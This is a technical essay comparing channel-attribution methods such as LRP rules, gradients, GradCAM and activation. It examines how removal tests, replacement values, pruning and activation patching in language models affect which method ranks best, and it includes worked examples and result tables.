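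Zero is a normal value for a single channel after a ReLU, because the channel outputs zero when its pattern is absent. Only the combination of many zeros is unusual, and networks can tolerate many of them. Bau and colleagues' network still recognised ski resorts almost as well with only 20 of a layer's 512 channels on, and disabling 20 random channels made no difference to Ghorbani and Zou's network. If unusual states were enough to cause a collapse, disabling random channels should have caused one too. Neither result rules out damage after hundreds of removals in an early or middle layer.

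Dreyer and colleagues' results also count against damage as the main cause of the differences between methods. Zeroing the most active channels first should push a layer away from its usual state faster than almost any other order. If the drop depended on the size of this push, activation would have ranked near the top, but it came last in all eight columns of their 2023 results. Damage may still inflate every method's scores.

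*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends including a random removal order in every perturbation test, along with a best-case order found by brute-force search. With both, a reader could see how much of the possible improvement over chance each method achieved.

### The replacement value

Zero is only one possible replacement. Ghorbani and Zou used each channel's average, and an experimenter could also copy the channel's values from another picture. The choice of replacement can change which method scores best. The output of the five-channel network is ReLU(2A + 6B − D) + ReLU(C) + 0 × E, and channels A to E have activations of 3.5, 1, 5, 4 and 10. Suppose their averages over the training pictures are 3, 0, 1, 4 and 6. B's pattern is so rare that its average rounds to zero. The table gives the mean drop over the five removals with each replacement.

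| Ranking | Order | Replace with zero | Replace with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-gamma (γ = 1) | A, C, B, E, D | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| LRP-z+ | C, A, B, E, D | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| LRP-epsilon | A, B, C, E, D | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Plain gradient | B, A, C, E, D | 11.4 | 9.2 |
| Activation | E, C, D, A, B | 5.6 | 4.8 |

LRP-gamma and the plain gradient swap first and fourth place. Channel A causes most of the change. Its activation is close to its average, so replacing it with that average lowers the output by only 1, whereas doing the same to B still lowers it by 6.

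Both replacements are valid. Zeroing a channel measures how much the output depends on the pattern being present at all, and using the average measures how much it depends on the pattern being stronger than usual. One drawback of the average is that when a channel is inactive on a given picture, it adds a trace of a pattern the picture doesn't contain.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the choice of replacement for removed pixels matters. They divided ImageNet pictures into patches, removed patches at random, and filled them in five ways: with the dataset's average colour, content from a random training picture, a colour sampled from the same picture, a simple inpainting algorithm, or a diffusion model that paints in plausible content. For each method, they averaged the network's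 probability for the original class over the course of the removal. A high average means the network can still use what remains of the picture.

The choice of replacement affected this average more than any other factor tested. Its typical effect was 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the patches. The diffusion model consistently gave the highest averages. Content from other training pictures did badly because it was inconsistent with the rest of the picture, even though each patch was natural in itself. Copying a channel's values from another photograph could cause the same problem inside a network.

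Blücher and colleagues also compared two ResNet-50s that were trained differently. One still predicted the correct class confidently when large parts of the picture were a constant colour. They attribute this to its training on heavily altered pictures, which taught it to ignore blank patches. We can't tell by looking at a replacement whether it will disrupt a particular network. The same is presumably true of setting a channel to zero, which is another reason not to compare scores between Dreyer and colleagues' four networks.

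The same supplement gives a little direct evidence from inside a network. Kumar and Ahuja deleted 12 concepts in a late layer of a ResNet-50, always in the same order, for one picture of a face. For concepts found by clustering, they compared replacing the deleted concepts with zeros and with two kinds of average. The probability of "face" was similar for all three replacements at the beginning and end, but it differed widely between the fourth and ninth deletions and fell fastest with zeros. The concepts therefore look fairly faithful with one replacement and less so with another. This is only one picture, and the experiment doesn't show whether changing the replacement would change the ranking of competing methods. Testing that for channels would require repeating Dreyer and colleagues' test with averages.

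### Why zeroing favours gradient times activation

A test that sets channels to zero measures the quantity that gradient times activation estimates. The test's design therefore favors LRP-epsilon, which is equivalent to gradient times activation in a ReLU network. GradCAM shares much of this advantage because it multiplies the gradient and the activation after averaging them. LRP-gamma and LRP-z+ share some of it because they multiply the activation by a modified gradient, and so assign no relevance to channels that are already at zero.

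If the test replaces each activation *a* with a different value *m*, the matching estimate is

drop ≈ (*a* − *m*) × ∂*y*/∂*a*

With the averages from the example, this gives A, B and C scores of 1, 6 and 4, and D and E scores of zero. Removing the channels in order of score produces a mean drop of 9.8, more than any ranking in the table. A first-order estimate can therefore regain its advantage if we adjust it to the new replacement.

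Blücher and colleagues observed a similar advantage with Shapley values for patches. Computing these values involves removing patches, so it also requires a choice of replacement. When both the method and the test filled patches by simple inpainting, the Shapley values scored 0.47 on a measure where a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. When only the method switched to the average colour, the score fell to 0.40. Across four kinds of replacement, the matching one was always the best or within 0.002 of the best. Even the mismatched Shapley values beat LRP, which scored 0.35, so the advantage from matching does not fully explain their lead over LRP.

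The advantage doesn't guarantee a good result, either. Input times gradient, the pixel version of gradient times activation, scored only 0.05 in the same test. LRP scored much higher, which suggests that Blücher and colleagues used rules other than LRP-epsilon in at least some layers, since LRP-epsilon would give nearly the same scores as input times gradient in a ReLU network. For channels, GradCAM beat LRP-epsilon on DeepLabV3+, even though LRP-epsilon matches the test more closely.

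Whether the advantage is a bias depends on the question. If the question is how much the output would drop if a channel were removed, a method that estimates this directly earns its higher score fairly. The result is weaker support for a broader claim, such as that LRP-epsilon best explains how the network reached its prediction.

### Most important first or least important first

An experimenter can also run a removal test backwards, removing the lowest-ranked features first. A good ranking should leave the output intact for as long as possible. In pixel tests, the two directions often favour different methods. Blücher and colleagues give an example with LRP, integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from a blank picture to the real one) and saliency (the size of the plain gradient). The table lists the methods from best to worst.

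| Removed patches filled with | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| Content from a training picture | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
| Output of a diffusion model | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

Changing either the direction or the replacement moves integrated gradients from first place to last or from last to first. In the full experiment, Blücher and colleagues ranked six methods and a random order on 100 pictures. They used 40 versions of the test, one for each combination of the five replacements, four patch counts and two networks. Across these versions, removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. Anyone promoting a method could pick the version in which it looks best. *From Flexibility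 to Manipulation* demonstrates this on several datasets and recommends ranking methods across many settings instead of one.

Blücher and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the random order. If random removal already destroys the prediction quickly, removing the most important patches first can't do much better, and the methods look alike. Removing the least important first leaves more room for differences. If the network withstands random removal well, the reverse holds. Consistent with this, the gap between methods correlated at 0.88 with the random-removal average when the most important patches were removed first, and at −0.92 when the least important were. With the most disruptive replacements, the random order consistently beat established methods.

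Their remedy, the symmetric relevance gain, subtracts the average output when the most important features are removed first from the average output when the least important are removed first. The result for random removal cancels out, and the 40 versions then produce only 7 rankings, which differ mainly among neighbouring and low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two one-directional measures.

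Dreyer and colleagues' experiment already contains both directions. After *k* steps of concept insertion, only the top *k* channels are on. Removing channels from the bottom of the ranking passes through exactly the same states in the opposite order. If *F* is a method's flipping score, *I* its insertion score and *T* the drop from emptying the layer, then

symmetric relevance gain = *I* + *F* − *T*

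*T* is the same for every method, so we can rank the methods by adding their two published scores. This gives the following sums for 2023, with the highest for each network in bold:

| Method | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | **9.92** | 6.54 | **5.22** | 2.84 |
| LRP-gamma | 9.67 | 5.53 | 4.70 | **3.06** |
| LRP-z+ | 8.88 | 5.14 | 4.38 | 2.89 |
| GradCAM | 9.68 | **7.70** | 4.18 | 2.36 |
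| Plain gradient | 9.70 | 7.43 | 4.17 | 2.33 |
| Activation | 6.32 | 4.46 | 3.66 | 1.96 |

LRP-epsilon leads on two networks, and GradCAM and LRP-gamma lead on one each. On YOLOv6, LRP-epsilon ranks third, just behind LRP-z+. For a random order, the sum would equal *T* on average, but the final scores don't include *T*.

The choice between flipping and insertion matters less here than it did for pixels. On DeepLabV3+ and YOLOv5, the two rank the methods identically, apart from a tie. On the UNet they disagree about the middle of the ranking, and on YOLOv6 about the top. But all of these tests use zeros as the replacement, and much of the disagreement among pixel tests appeared only when Blücher and colleagues varied the replacement.

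### What a single area leaves out

Even when the removal direction and replacement are fixed, the area under a pixel-flipping curve can hide different kinds of decline. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports these curves for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with removed pixels filled by inpainting. The curve for integrated gradients fell by far the fastest at first, then levelled off. The review links the early fall to adversarial examples, images in which small changes mislead a network, and notes that these did not arise with LRP.

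A steep early fall may therefore mean that a method has found where the network is easiest to upset, rather than the features it relied on. This matters for LRP-epsilon, GradCAM and the plain gradient, because their early lead in the UNet layer that Dreyer and colleagues plotted also comes from sensitivity to small changes. Silencing a whole channel is a much cruder intervention than altering a few pixels, so the effect may be weaker for channels, but we cannot tell from the published areas whether it occurs.

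In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) examined tests for pixel heatmaps using measures from psychometrics, where they serve to check whether psychological tests give consistent results. They found that researchers calculate the heatmap tests in different ways, which can significantly change a method's score. The tests can also be statistically unreliable on individual heatmaps, which averaging over pictures hides, so rankings of methods based on them can be untrustworthy.

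Dreyer and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over 100 predictions and about 20 layers. But an average can be stable even if the best method changes from picture to picture, and someone who wants to understand one detection needs to know how often that happens. The researchers could measure this with their existing data by counting the predictions on which each method performs best.

### Retraining after removal

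Retraining answers the objection that the network is being tested on images unlike those it was trained on. Explanation methods also score much worse with retraining. On several large image datasets, Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods were no better than a random order at finding the pixels whose removal lowers a retrained network's accuracy. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many estimates for each image, beat the random order. According to a NeurIPS review of the paper (2019), such methods succeed by removing objects completely.

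That result shows that retraining measures whether the remaining pixels contain enough information for some network to classify the picture, not which pixels the original network used. If a method removes only a dog's ears, the new network can learn to recognise the dog by its legs, and the ears appear unimportant even if the original network depended on them.

Removing part of an image can also reveal what was there, since a dog-shaped hole still shows that there was a dog. Earlier work had found that different evaluation strategies give conflicting rankings and can require a prohibitive amount of computation. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, by Rong and colleagues (2022), then analysed pixel-removal tests with information theory. Blücher and colleagues cite it for the finding that information leaks through the shape of the removed area.

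With channels, the leak could be worse. Suppose we zeroed the 20 highest-ranked channels for each training picture and retrained the layers above. Horse pictures would tend to lose the same horse channels, and the retrained network could learn that their absence means "horse". We could avoid this by removing the same channels from every picture, but then we would be testing which channels matter in general, as in pruning, rather than which mattered for one prediction. Retraining is therefore a poor way to compare the six scores, though it is a good way to show that unfamiliar inputs distort pixel tests.

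### Rebuilding the output

Kumar and Ahuja reject removal altogether and propose to check whether an explanation contains enough to reconstruct the network's output. Their test, called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), is for explanations that consist of a set of concepts with an importance for each class. It multiplies the strength of each concept in a picture by its importance and adds up the products:

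estimated logit for class *i* = Σₖ *importance*ᵢₖ × *strength*ₖ

This sum is the surrogate, a stand-in for the network's final layer. SURF compares the surrogate's output with the real output in two ways. One is the average error of the logits over all classes. The other is half the summed absolute difference between the class probabilities, which is the share of probability that the surrogate assigns to the wrong classes. A perfect explanation scores 0 on both.

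Kumar and Ahuja checked the test itself on a ResNet-50 retrained on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. They started with an explanation that copied the final layer's weights exactly, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally randomised the concepts too. SURF's logit error rose from 0 to 2.70 and then 3.17, as it should. An older surrogate, which uses the concepts to rebuild the layer's activations, still gave a perfect score with random importances because it doesn't use them. Another, which trains a small network on the concepts, picked the same class as the original network 97.6% of the time when the concepts were random, but only 9% when they were perfect. A trained surrogate can evidently extract the predicted class from concepts that explain nothing, much as a probe can find information that a network doesn't use.

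They then tested seven methods for discovering concepts, with five concepts per class. The best was a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection. It still assigned 19.5% of the probability to the wrong classes. In the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, the lowest shares for any method tested were 56.7% on a VGG11 and 22.6% on an InceptionV3. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful.

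One of them, CRAFT, had previously been evaluated by setting concepts to zero and measuring the class logit, a test much like concept flipping. Under SURF it misassigned 87.8% of the probability on the ResNet-50, although it chose the right class for 90.6% of pictures. This doesn't show that the removal test was wrong, because SURF includes errors on every class, while a ranking of channels for "horse" covers only that class. Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the error to SURF applying concepts that CRAFT derived from pictures of one class to pictures of others.

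In its present form, SURF can't settle the comparison of channel rankings. It works only in the final layer, where the output is a weighted sum, and Kumar and Ahuja leave intermediate layers to future work. In the final layer, removal has few of the problems described above, because zeroing any group of channels, in any order, lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their contributions.

It is also unclear how to turn the six scores into a surrogate. If we treat each channel as a concept and use the plain gradient as its importance, SURF reproduces the final layer perfectly, because the gradient is the learned weight. If we use gradient times activation, SURF multiplies by the activation a second time and gives the wrong answer. We could instead add up the scores directly and compare the total with the logit, but then all the LRP rules would do well by design, however differently they rank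 the channels.

A compromise would be to compare the summed scores of random groups of channels with the drops measured when those groups are removed. Blücher and colleagues mention such a test for pixels, called sensitivity-n. It depends on the scores' sizes as well as their order, and it works in any layer. In the five-channel network, it would show that LRP-epsilon overestimates the drop from removing A and B together and that LRP-z+ underestimates the drop from removing either one alone. It still requires a replacement value, so an experimenter would have to run it with both zeros and averages to see whether the result depends on that choice.

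## Do other networks and tasks give the same order?

On the four segmentation and detection networks, LRP-epsilon came first most often, activation came last, and the order of the other methods depended on the network. Experiments on image classifiers, pruning and language models only partly match this order. LRP-z+ beats LRP-epsilon on one classifier and loses to it on another. At pruning, LRP-z+ beats a version of gradient times activation. A case where simple arithmetic determines the best order helps show where such differences can come from.

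### When only a weighted sum remains

A ResNet averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions and computes each logit as a weighted sum of these averages. If *a*ₖ is the average activation of channel *k*, *w*ₖ its weight and *b* a constant, then

*y* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

Zeroing a group of channels lowers *y* by the sum of their products *w*ₖ*a*ₖ, so removing the *n* channels with the largest products gives the largest possible drop for *n* removals. The best five channels include the best four, so ranking channels by this product is optimal at every stage of both flipping and insertion. This is the ranking by gradient times activation, because the gradient of *y* with respect to *a*ₖ is *w*ₖ.

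LRP-epsilon and GradCAM produce the same ranking here. So does LRP-gamma if the logit is positive, because it scales all the positive products by one factor and all the negative ones by another. LRP-z+ agrees on the channels with positive products and ties the rest. Only activation, which leaves out *w*ₖ, and the plain gradient, which leaves out *a*ₖ, can put the helpful channels in the wrong order. (If the test replaces channels with their averages, the adjusted estimate from the last section gives the best order, and none of the six methods is sure to match it.)

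LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma can therefore disagree only at layers with at least one more nonlinear step between them and the logit. In a ResNet, these are all the layers except the last. In VGG-16, they also include the last convolutional layer, because two fully connected layers with ReLUs come between it and the final sum.

### Three image classifiers

The closest follow-up to the segmentation and detection experiment is *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group. The researchers wanted to describe how a network typically recognises a class, so that they could spot predictions made for unusual reasons. For each training picture of a class, they scored every channel in a layer. They then grouped pictures with similar scores and averaged the scores in each group to get a prototype. One prototype for "flamingo" represents flamingos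 standing in water.

They compared six ways of scoring the channels on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, using 20 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The removal test resembled concept flipping, except that they removed channels in the order given by the nearest prototype instead of the picture's own scores. Each ranking was therefore an average over many pictures. The table gives the resulting areas, averaged over layers, with the highest for each network in bold.

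| Score | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | 12.2 | **14.2** | 7.4 |
| Gradient times activation | 12.2 | **14.2** | 6.7 |
| LRP-z+ with LRP-epsilon on top | **12.6** | 13.6 | **7.5** |
| Guided backpropagation | 12.0 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| Activation (maximum) | 11.9 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| Activation (mean) | 11.1 | 13.1 | 5.9 |

The mixed LRP recipe uses LRP-z+ in the convolutional layers and LRP-epsilon in the fully connected ones. Guided backpropagation is gradient times activation, except that it sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. The comparison doesn't include LRP-gamma or the plain gradient.

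LRP-epsilon and gradient times activation score the same on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, as they should in networks built from ReLUs. On EfficientNet-B0, which uses SiLUs, LRP-epsilon scores 0.7 higher, with standard errors of 0.03. This suggests that LRP's average slope for a SiLU predicts the effect of removing features better than the slope at the current value does. But EfficientNet also multiplies its channels by factors that it computes from the picture, and LRP's handling of these could account for some of the difference.

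Whether LRP-epsilon or the mixed recipe ranks higher depends on the network. The mixed recipe is 0.4 ahead on VGG-16 and 0.6 behind on ResNet-18, and both gaps are several times the standard errors. The ResNet-18 gap is an average over the four depths that Dreyer and colleagues measured. At the last depth, only a weighted sum remains to be computed, so the two recipes must tie. The average gap at the other three depths is about 0.8.

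These results fit the idea that LRP-z+ helps by filtering out gradient noise. VGG-16 has no shortcuts, so Balduzzi and colleagues' analysis implies that its gradients are noisier than a ResNet's. DeepLabV3+, which contains a ResNet, also favoured LRP-epsilon over LRP-z+. EfficientNet-B0 fits less well, because it also has shortcuts and the mixed recipe still scores higher. But that lead is only 0.1, the smallest difference the rounded scores can show.

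Activation does much better than in segmentation. Maximum activation is about 2% below LRP-epsilon on VGG-16, compared with 38% below on the UNet's flipping test, and on each of the other two networks one form of activation beats guided backpropagation. One likely reason is that most ImageNet pictures have one main subject, so fewer of the active channels respond to something else. Another is the averaging, since a channel that responds to a rider will be active in some pictures of horses but will rank lower in the average over all of them.

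Dreyer and colleagues left out GradCAM, arguing that it locates features in the picture and can't score channels. But they had used it to score channels in the segmentation and detection comparison. We therefore don't know whether GradCAM's lead on DeepLabV3+ would carry over to a ResNet classifier, though at the last depth GradCAM would have to tie with LRP-epsilon.

In a separate test, Dreyer and colleagues measured whether a picture's channel scores reveal its class. They took eight classes from one animal family, such as eight kinds of snake, and assigned each unseen picture to the class whose prototype fitted best. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With LRP-epsilon, 56.4% of the assignments were correct on VGG-16, 66.5% on ResNet-18 and 71.3% on EfficientNet-B0. The corresponding figures were 42.3%, 56.5% and 50.2% for the mixed recipe, and 27.5%, 39.5% and 36.1% for maximum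 activation. The comparison is not quite fair to activation, because LRP starts from the logit of a particular class and so already has information about the class. That advantage can't explain why LRP-epsilon beats the mixed recipe, which also starts from that logit.

Dreyer and colleagues also varied the number of prototypes per class. With more prototypes, each one averages over fewer, more similar pictures. This improved the ranking when they removed only the top 10% of channels, but made no significant difference when they removed all of them. They conclude that a few broad prototypes work better late in the removal. The best number of prototypes therefore depends on how many channels are removed, even though every ranking comes from LRP-epsilon. Noise would produce this pattern, since averaging over more pictures reduces it. So would channels that matter a little in every picture of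 a class but rank low in any single one.

### Which pictures show what a channel does?

A ranking identifies channels only by number, so researchers typically illustrate each one with a few example images. The usual method, activation maximisation, picks the images in which the channel is most active. Achtibat and colleagues argue that these can mislead because the network doesn't always use a channel most when it is most active. They propose relevance maximisation, which picks the images in which LRP gives the channel the most relevance for some output.

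Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 in one picture, where the gradient is zero, and an activation of 4 in another, where the gradient is 3. Activation maximisation selects the first picture, although the channel contributed nothing to the prediction there. Relevance maximisation with LRP-epsilon selects the second, where the relevance is 12.

The chosen examples also depend on the output. For a channel in VGG-16's last convolutional layer that responds to fur, Achtibat and colleagues show the 12 image segments that mattered most for "dog", and the same channel could have a different set for another class. This would help with another channel in the same layer, which Dreyer and colleagues describe in the prototype study as responding to spider webs, or thin lines in general. In pictures of cartons, they think it probably responds to the print on the box or to a watermark. Someone who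 had seen only the spider webs would be puzzled that this channel matters for "carton".

The choice of examples affects the label people give a channel but not the channel's rank. The examples also can't confirm the ranking, because if LRP overestimates a channel's importance in some pictures, relevance maximisation will tend to select those pictures.

### Pruning

Pruning experiments remove far more channels than anyone would inspect, and they start with the least important. In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) used LRP-z+ to choose which channels to delete. Four of them had helped develop LRP. The researchers compared LRP-z+ with the size of a channel's weights, the gradient, and the Taylor score, which is Molchanov and colleagues' version of gradient times activation. At each step they deleted 5% of the channels in the whole network, retrained it and recomputed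 the scores. The table gives the percentage test accuracy on several image collections.

| Network and dataset | Deleted | Unpruned | Weights | Gradient | Taylor | LRP-z+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.6 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 83.0 | **84.0** |
| VGG-16, Event 8 | 55% | 96.0 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.8 | **93.3** |
| VGG-16, Oxford Flower 102 | 70% | 82.3 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 72.1 | **74.6** |
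| ResNet-50, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.3 | 80.2 | 78.7 | 80.3 | **85.4** |
| ResNet-50, Event 8 | 55% | 96.2 | 88.3 | 86.4 | 87.6 | **94.2** |

Without retraining, the differences were much larger. Yeom and colleagues gave each method ten pictures from each of three random ImageNet classes and measured how well the pruned network still classified those three classes. At the pruning level where the methods differed most, LRP-z+ beat the Taylor score by 9.6 percentage points on VGG-16, 61.8 on ResNet-18 and 51.8 on ResNet-50.

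The pruning comparison changes several things besides the propagation rule, though its result looks like the opposite of the one on DeepLabV3+, where gradient-based scores beat LRP-z+. LRP starts from the class output, and Yeom and colleagues gave every picture a starting relevance of 1, whereas the Taylor score estimates the change in the network's error. When the network classifies a picture correctly and confidently, small changes hardly affect the error, so the picture contributes almost nothing to the Taylor score.

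The methods also delete channels from different parts of the network. Concept flipping ranks channels within one layer, whereas this experiment ranked them across all layers at once. LRP-z+ at first deleted mainly channels near the output and kept those in early layers, while the gradient and Taylor scores spread their deletions much more evenly. LRP's lead may therefore come partly from choosing better layers rather than better channels within a layer. Pruning with LRP-z+ also saves less computation. On Scene 15, the resulting VGG-16 needed 6.94 billion multiply-and-add operations per picture, compared with 4.66 billion when pruned with the Taylor score.

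A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence of noise. Yeom and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 1,000 neurons to classify points on a plane, then deleted a third of the neurons in one step. They repeated this with different random sets of ten reference points per class. The 250 neurons that LRP-z+ ranked as most important overlapped by 93 to 94% on average between any two sets, compared with 46 to 51% for the Taylor score. The Taylor score still did worse with 200 points per class, so a shortage of reference points isn't the whole explanation.

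Pruning also depends on a different part of the ranking than flipping does. Molchanov and colleagues found that, over all the channels of their bird network, the Taylor score rose with both activation and gradient. Among the 10% of channels with the lowest Taylor scores, it followed activation much more closely. A channel with almost no activation will have a Taylor score near zero almost regardless of its gradient. Activation can therefore be a reasonable guide to which channels a network doesn't need, even if it is a poor guide to which ones it needs most.

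In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited* (2024), Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues optimised the choice of LRP rules. They divided each network into four parts (the fully connected layers, and the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the other layers) and searched for the best rule in each. They also considered whether to delete channels with negative relevance first or those with relevance near zero. In their example, channels for cat features have negative relevance for the class "corgi". Deleting these first would raise the corgi score, but the network needs them if it still has to recognise cats.

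With tuned rules, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues could remove more of the network than earlier work had while keeping accuracy high. They also found that the rules that give the best explanations are not necessarily the best for pruning. This is compatible with LRP-z+ gaining on LRP-epsilon as more channels are removed, but doesn't establish it, because pruning starts from the opposite end of the ranking. Yeom and colleagues tested only one LRP rule, so their results can't settle the question either. They report that that rule's lead over the other criteria depends on how many convolutional channels they delete.

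Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, observe that one-off rankings from LRP and similar methods become much less reliable when many neurons are deleted without retraining, because the scores come from the intact network. Their method works backwards from the output layer. It cuts each neuron's outgoing connections, measures the change in the probability of the correct class, and deletes the neuron immediately unless the cut does statistically significant harm to at least one class. Later measurements therefore reflect the earlier deletions.

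Bauvin and colleagues report that this beat every alternative they tried, including an LRP ranking and integrated gradients. However, both they and the LRP researchers were promoting their own methods. Their method both measures effects directly and updates them, so we can't tell how much each contributes. They also point out that pruning a channel can remove more than setting it to zero does. Where a shortcut adds two layers together, the layers must keep the same number of channels, so deleting one channel means deleting its partners too. A score for the single channel doesn't include the damage from deleting its partners.

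### Language models

In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) have since used LRP to prune large language models. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) checked scores against measured interventions in eight language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, which is a more informative way to compare the scores.

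They used pairs of short texts in which the model has to predict the last name, such as "Then, Bob and Alice went to the shop. Bob gave a book to Alice". The second text in each pair swaps the roles of the two people. They measured what a component does by activation patching, which means they copied its activation from the second text into the model's run on the first and recorded how far the preference for the right name shifted. The replacement value is therefore the one the component takes on a closely matched input, rather than zero or an average.

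Attribution patching estimates the same shift without running the intervention, by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. This is the adjusted first-order estimate from the last section. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced the gradient in this formula with the modified gradient from LRP and called the result relevance patching. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass.

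The table gives each estimate's correlation with the measured shifts over 100 sentence pairs, where 1 is a perfect match. The components are the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of fully connected layers, and the residual stream. Attention layers move information between words, and the residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

| Model | Residual stream: gradient | LRP | Attention: gradient | LRP | Fully connected: gradient | LRP |
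|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
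| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

LRP is closer in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin. The exception is attention in GPT-2 small, where both estimates are excellent. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model, LRP is still closer, but its correlations are only 0.55 to 0.62, so the high correlations may not hold for much larger models.

For the weighted sums, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the basic rule, which is LRP-epsilon with ε = 0 and agrees with the gradient. All of the improvement comes from the parts of a language model that are not weighted sums, so this result does not show that LRP-gamma or LRP-z+ is better.

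One of these is normalisation. BatchNorm in a trained image network multiplies by fixed constants, but a language model divides each list of activations by a measure of its current size. Suppose a layer divides two values by the length of the vector they form. For the values 3 and 4, the length is 5 and the first output is 0.6. If the other sentence gives 5 and 0, the length is still 5 and the first output is 1, a rise of 0.4. Attribution patching uses the first output's gradients at the starting point, 0.128 and −0.096, and predicts a rise of 2 × 0.128 + (−4) × (−0.096) = 0.64. LRP treats the length as a constant and predicts 2/5 = 0.4, which is exactly right.

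LRP is right here because the length didn't change, which is more likely when the two inputs are closely matched. If we set the 4 to zero and left the 3 alone, the output would rise from 0.6 to 1. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.38, which is nearly correct, while LRP predicts no change. LRP's advantage in this experiment may therefore depend on the choice of replacement, and a test that set components to zero might give a different result.

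Language models also often use smooth activation functions like the SiLU, for which LRP's ratio of output to input differs from the slope. Lowering a SiLU's input from 1 to 0 reduces the output by 0.73, which equals the ratio at 1. Raising the input from 1 to 2 increases the output by 1.03, which is closer to the slope at 1, 0.93. The ratio is therefore better suited to removal than to patching, where the replacement may be higher or lower than the original.

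The Qwen2 and Gemma2 models also contain gates, which multiply two activations. If the activations are 3 and 4, the product is 12, and gradient times activation gives each factor the full 12. That matches the drop in the product from zeroing either factor, but the two scores add up to 24, twice what the gate produced. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues gave each factor half the product, here 6. The two scores then add up to the effect of zeroing both factors, but each underestimates the effect of zeroing that factor alone, as with LRP-z+ for channels A and B in the five-channel network.

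Attention also uses multiplication, since a layer computes a weight for each earlier word and multiplies that word's activations by it. An existing LRP rule treats these weights as constants. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't use it, but they suggest that choosing rules for attention more carefully could improve the results. They changed the treatment of normalisation, activation functions and gates together, so we can't tell which change matters most. None of these changes would make a difference in an ordinary ReLU image network. The closest parallel is EfficientNet-B0, where LRP-epsilon also beat gradient times activation.

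The correlations come from replacing one component at a time, so they don't show what happens as removals accumulate. Each component is also the whole output of a layer at one word, which may combine hundreds of activations. A further experiment by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, on Pythia-70M, comes closer to concept insertion. They kept only the highest-scoring features from a sparse autoencoder, set the others to their averages, and measured how well the model still matched verbs to singular and plural subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 individual neurons accounted for only half.

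In that experiment, they compared LRP with integrated gradients, which calculated the gradient separately at ten points between the original activation and its replacement. LRP did about as well on the autoencoder's features and somewhat better on individual neurons, with far less computation.

### The comparisons side by side

The rows test different things, so a score that leads in one needn't lead in another.

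| Researchers | Scores compared | Networks | Test | Which led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyer and colleagues (prototypes) | LRP-epsilon, mixed LRP, gradient times activation, guided backpropagation, activation | VGG-16, ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 | Remove top channels | Mixed LRP on VGG-16 and, barely, EfficientNet-B0; LRP-epsilon tied with gradient times activation on ResNet-18 |
| Molchanov and colleagues | Gradient times activation, activation and others | VGG-16 and others | Match measured single removals | Gradient times activation ahead of activation |
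| Yeom and colleagues | LRP-z+, Taylor, gradient, weights | VGG-16, AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | Prune least important channels | LRP-z+ in most cases |
| Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues | LRP with different rules in different layers | VGG, ResNet, vision transformer | Prune without retraining | LRP with rules tuned for pruning |
| Bauvin and colleagues | Measured effects, LRP, integrated gradients and others | Convolutional networks, vision transformers | Prune without retraining | Measured effects, updated during pruning |
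| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | LRP, gradient | Eight language models | Match measured single replacements | LRP in 23 of 24 comparisons |
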